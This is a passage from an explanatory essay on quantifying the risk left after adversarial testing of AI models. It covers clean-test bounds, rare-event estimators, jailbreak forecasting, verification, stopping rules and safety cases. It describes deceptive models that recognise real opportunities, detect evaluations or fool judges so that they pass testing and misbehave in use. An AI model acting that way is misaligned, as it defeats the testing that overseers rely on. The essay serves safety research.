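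A developer who discovers a batch of mislabelled rewards can more simply return to a version of the model saved before that batch and train it again with corrected scores. The new version never receives the mistaken rewards, so nobody has to wonder whether later penalties removed their effects or hid them. Retraining takes time and computing power, and it helps only with mistakes that somebody finds.

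### The missing test

No one appears to have published a direct test of Karnofsky's hope. Researchers would have to train a model with a judge that mistakenly rewards manipulation in a known share of cases, run an adversarial search on the model, and then measure how often it still manipulated in the kinds of case the judge had got wrong. Ward and colleagues and Wong and colleagues varied the penalties and judges but did not search for new inputs, and Williams and colleagues added safety examples that did not target the manipulation. Nor has anyone published good estimates of how often judges give today's most capable models the wrong reward, or of how well those models can predict which manipulations a judge will miss.

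## How much risk is left when the search finds nothing more?

When the adversary stops finding failures, the developer has to decide whether to release the model. A long run of tests without a failure suggests that failures are rare, but the estimate of how rare depends on how closely the tests resemble real use and on what the developer believed before testing.

### A bound from clean tests

Hubinger works through a simple case in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. In this case, the model has the same unknown probability p of behaving acceptably on each occasion, whether in testing or in use, and the occasions are independent. The developer starts with a uniform prior, treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

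The chance of passing m tests is pᵐ. After m clean tests, Bayes' rule therefore gives each value of p a weight of (m + 1)pᵐ, where the factor m + 1 makes the weights add up to 1. To find the chance that the model also behaves acceptably in all n uses, we average pⁿ over those weights:

$$\int_0^1 p^n\,(m+1)\,p^m\,dp=\frac{m+1}{m+n+1}$$

The chance of at least one failure in use is what remains:

$$P(\text{at least one failure})=\frac{n}{m+n+1}$$

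If a billion tests find no failures, the risk of at least one failure in the next ten million uses is about 1%. With ten million clean tests and a billion uses, the risk is about 99%. To get it down to 1%, a developer needs roughly a hundred clean tests for every use.

Running enough tests is impractical for a popular chatbot. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that rate, showing that the risk of any failure over one year is only 1% would take about 90 trillion tests without a failure. All of them would have to come after the last change to the weights, because each correction produces a slightly different model.

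The tests in the formula are random samples of real use, unlike an adversary's attempts. If an adversary is a thousand times as likely as a random test to hit a failure, as Redwood's contractors roughly were for the same money, each of its attempts that finds no failure counts as much as a thousand random tests that find none. But this holds only for the kinds of failure the adversary is good at finding, and its attempts may provide no evidence about other kinds.

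The prior matters even more. The table shows the risk over a billion uses after the same ten million clean tests, for developers who started with different beliefs.

| Belief before testing | Chance of at least one failure in use |
|---|---|
| Every failure rate is equally likely | 99% |
| 50% that the model never fails, otherwise every rate is equally likely | 1 in 10 million |
| 50% that the model never fails, otherwise it fails once in a billion uses | 31% |

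The second developer is reassured because nearly all the failure rates they thought possible would have caused failures in testing. The third has learned almost nothing, because they were worried about a failure rate too low for ten million tests to reveal.

A developer can avoid choosing a prior by asking which failure rates would make a clean result unlikely. If the failure rate were above 3/m, m tests would have less than a 5% chance of finding no failures. Ten million clean tests therefore count strongly against rates above three in ten million, but a rate just below that would still produce about 300 failures in a billion uses.

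### When harm takes several failures

Hubinger also considers systems that can survive one failure but not several. Under the same assumptions, the chance of at least k failures in use is

$$\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{n-i}{m+n+1-i}\;\approx\;\left(\frac{n}{m+n}\right)^{k}$$

With a billion tests and ten million uses, the chance of at least two failures is about one in 10,000, and the chance of at least three is about one in a million. With ten million tests and a billion uses, those chances are 98% and 97%, so being able to survive one or two failures hardly helps.

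Requiring the failures to be consecutive lowers the risk far more. Even with ten million tests and a billion uses, the chance of two failures in a row is at most about one in 50,000.

These better figures assume that failures are independent, which is reasonable for random faults. But a model that misbehaves because it has detected a real opportunity will probably still detect it at the next step, so its second failure may follow directly from the first.

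### When the model can choose

The bound survives one kind of deception. Suppose a deceptive model cannot tell tests from use, and picks p to give itself the best chance of passing every test and then misbehaving at least once. It maximises pᵐ(1 − pⁿ), which gives

$$p^n=\frac{m}{m+n}$$

If the system passes, it misbehaves in use with probability n/(m + n), almost exactly the earlier answer. Testing also catches it 63% of the time with a billion tests and ten million uses, but less than 5% of the time with those numbers reversed.

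The bound fails if the model can tell tests from real use. Suppose ten of the ten million uses are opportunities to misbehave that the model can recognise as real, and nothing like them appeared in testing. For those ten, m, the number of relevant tests, is zero, and the formula gives a 10/11 chance of at least one failure. That figure should not be taken literally, because a uniform prior is a crude guide to a model's motives, but even a trillion more ordinary tests would not change it.

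Even a partial difference between testing and use can raise the risk. If the situations that cause a failure are 100 times as common in use as in testing, the 1% risk from a billion tests and ten million uses rises to about 50%. Hubinger thought it might be quite hard to guarantee identical conditions, because that seems to require that no difference be detectable at all. Any estimate of the remaining risk should therefore include measurements of evaluation awareness as well as the number of tests.

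### Estimating failures that nobody has observed

The Alignment Research Center's plan to train models to lower their estimated risk of catastrophe requires an estimator that works for events too rare to sample. Wu and Hilton (2024) tested some early candidates on a small, exact version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*.

Wu and Hilton used three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers, and fed them eight kinds of random text, such as hexadecimal strings or bits of Python code. The task was to estimate how often a model's top prediction for the next word fragment would be one particular fragment. To find the true frequencies, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of text, and they chose fragments with frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimator could run the model only about 65,000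 times, so ordinary sampling would usually produce no examples of the event.

One group of methods used importance sampling. The estimator draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the event more common, then corrects for having done so:

$$P_{x\sim p}\big[M(x)=t\big]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\big[M(x)=t\big]\right]$$

Here p(x) is the true chance of input x, M(x) is the model's prediction, t is the target fragment, and the last factor is 1 if the prediction is t and 0 otherwise. If an input is 10,000 times as likely under q as under p, each hit on that input counts as 1/10,000 of a hit.

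The other group of methods extrapolates from the model's activations without looking for any input that causes the event. The best of these methods splits each set of activations into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns about 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

Importance sampling was more accurate. On the four-layer model, the best importance sampling method was typically off by a factor of about 5, compared with 9 for the best extrapolation method and 14 for always giving the same well-chosen estimate. These figures overstate the methods' accuracy, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs using the true frequencies, which a developer would not have.

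They remained more interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, so training a model to lower that estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training. Extrapolation might work even when a search can't find such inputs. For example, if a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but anyone can estimate that hash's probability by treating the outputs as random.

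Wu and Hilton suggest applying this to deceptive models. A developer would define a distribution of inputs that gives some probability, however small, to anything the model might encounter in use, and then estimate the chance of a catastrophe on an input drawn from it. The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model could not trigger it by accident. Their experiments were much simpler than this, because each input consisted of independently chosen fragments and each "behaviour" was a single predicted fragment.

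*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) revisited the same models and data without the adjustment. For the rarest events, importance sampling often found no input that triggered the event and gave an estimate of exactly zero. A developer who read a failed search as proof of safety would make the same mistake. The extrapolation method's estimates were too high, especially for the rarest events.

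Their own method breaks one very rare event into a series of less rare ones. It starts with many sets of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of the survivors and repeats. If one in ten survives each of eight rounds, the estimate is one in 100 million. These estimates were closer to the truth on average than those from the older extrapolation method, but more scattered. When the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, as a safety team might want, the older method did better because it tended to overestimate.

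### Forecasting from near misses

A second approach relies on the fact that a language model can answer the same request differently each time. A request that the model refuses in one test may succeed once in 10,000 attempts, and that probability is informative even if no failure has occurred. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this probability for each request in a small test set and extrapolate to the worst request in a much larger one.

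Jones and colleagues found that the logarithm of the highest probabilities tends to follow a power law in the number of requests. Suppose the worst request in 100 succeeds once in 10⁶ attempts, and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third again with each tenfold increase in requests, the worst request in 10,000 will succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. In practice, the researchers fit the power law to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

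Their main experiments asked several Claude models for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast 90,000. But the average error across all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or about a factor of 50, so some errors must have been very large. About a third of the forecasts were too low. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer.

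Jones and colleagues extrapolated across at most three powers of ten and assumed that real requests come from the same source as the test requests. The method also requires failures to range gradually from mild to severe. If a model misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, its probability of misbehaving might be close to zero on every test request, so there would be no trend to extrapolate.

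In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate these probabilities by steering a model's activations to make an unsafe version of it, collecting that version's answers, and reweighting them by how likely the original model was to give them. This matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

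The same work shows that checking only one answer per request can greatly understate the risk. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the team took only its most likely answer to each. With 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Harmless-looking changes in wording also mattered. For another model, Phi-4, one paraphrase of a question about spreading xenophobia raised the chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

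Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering. It also relies on a judge, which a capable misaligned model might fool.

Liu and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful answer by starting many answers at once and pausing at intervals to copy the unfinished ones that look most likely to turn harmful, judging by the model's activations. If an unfinished answer stands for 1% of the probability and the method makes ten copies, each copy stands for 0.1%. They prove that the estimate is right on average, however the method chooses which answers to copy. A single run can still return zero if it never produces one of the rare harmful answers, which is more likely if the model's activations give no early sign of misbehaviour.

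### What a proof would cover

Formal verification could remove the uncertainty, at least for some set of inputs. Testing can show only that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst failure found, whereas a verifier proves that the worst case is no worse than some limit. If that limit is acceptable, the developer can stop searching that set.

The best-developed certificates cover small regions around known inputs. One might show that changing each pixel of a photograph by up to a fixed amount cannot alter its label. In 2019, Kohli and colleagues reported progress on such proofs and on extending them to other kinds of network and other properties, but said that the methods did not scale easily to modern systems. Their verifier could also raise false alarms. A certificate for one photograph does not cover a different photograph, so even a large collection of certificates falls far short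 of covering every text a user might type.

AI systems can now produce and check very large mathematical proofs, which may make verification more practical. But a prover still needs a specification, which is an exact mathematical relationship between a network's inputs and outputs, and nobody has one for honesty.

Wu and Hilton mention that a vague property can be made exact by defining it as another model's verdict. For example, "The model writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4, given the code and a fixed question, ends its answer with "YES". A verifier could then try to prove that no input leads to that verdict, though it would have to analyse both models together. The proof would guarantee only that the judge model never gives that verdict, and a model that has learned which failures the judge misses could satisfy it while misbehaving.

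### Rules for when to stop

Without a proof, a developer needs a rule for deciding when a search has gone far enough. Stopping when the current adversary finds nothing more is a weak rule. If a search has found nothing for six months and continues at the same pace, the formula gives a 50% chance that it will find something in the next six. That is no better than the team's position in Christiano's example, where each failure takes twice as long to find as the last.

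A better rule would use the kinds of failure found as well as their number. I. J. Good developed a formula, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, that estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of failures. If an adversary has found 400 failures of 50 kinds, and 12 of those kinds appeared only once, the chance is about 12/400, or 3%. This estimate requires all 400 failures to come from the same version of the model, and it covers only what this adversary would find if it carried on in the same way.

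Adversaries that played no part in training can expose failures that the training adversary missed. Kohli and colleagues report that many image classifiers that seemed robust to weak attacks had essentially 0% accuracy under stronger ones. The Go programs that resisted their old opponents still lost to new ones. If ten fresh adversaries have failed, the formula gives the next one a 1/12 chance of success, provided it is similarly skilled. Getting that chance below 1% would take about a hundred failed adversaries. A developer could hardly hire that many expert teams, and a hundred copies of one AI auditor would miss the same failures.

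The third check measures how well the searchers find failures. One team plants failures in copies of the model, and another team, which does not know what they are, looks for them. Suppose the searchers find 15 of 20 planted failures and 30 real ones. If real failures are as easy to find as planted ones, those 30 are about three quarters of the total, and about ten remain. Even if the searchers found all 20 planted failures and no real ones, they would still have about a 5% chance of missing the next planted failure.

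The weak point is the assumption that planted and real failures are equally easy to find. In *AuditBench*, the search's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The planting team should therefore use several methods and include triggers that the searchers cannot produce. If the searchers find every planted failure except the ones with those triggers, the developer learns which risks need another safeguard.

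A developer could combine the three checks and set the thresholds before the search begins. It might require that the chance of a new kind of failure is below 1%, that 20 varied new adversaries have failed, and that searchers found at least 19 of 20 planted failures. The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, but choosing them in advance stops the developer from ending the search when it happens to have found nothing new for a while. Passing would support a claim only about failures that people and their tools know how to stage, and would not show what the model does when it is sure that nobody staged the situation.

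### What safety cases ask for

Developers have begun to organise such evidence into safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces their history to the nuclear industry in 1965 and lists later uses in cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a safety case has four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold.

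For a claim based on tests that found no failures, the objective would be a tolerable chance of failure, the evidence would be the test results, and the scope would be the number and kind of uses covered. The hardest part would be the argument, where the developer would have to explain why test results carry over to use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* notes that a developer could instead argue that its system is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That argument gets weaker as models improve.

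In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. Under the guidelines, as summarised in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress. This addresses the assumption the bound depends on. The other practices in the summary, such as live monitoring and repeated attacks on the training environment, reduce risk but do not quantify what remains.

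OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, also describes safeguards after training, including sandboxed environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment once the public can use it. Outsiders are also starting to check some of the claims. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. One of the four claims the team will assess is that strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out attempts at subversion, which resembles the test with fresh adversaries. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that another assessor, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations.

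According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, OpenAI warns that the results of adversarial audits depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and do not show how often a problem occurs in real use. OpenAI considers fixed tests, adversarial audits and observation of real use more convincing together than any one of them alone. A model can pass the first two by recognising that it is being tested. Observation of real use avoids this problem, but reveals a failure only after it has happened.
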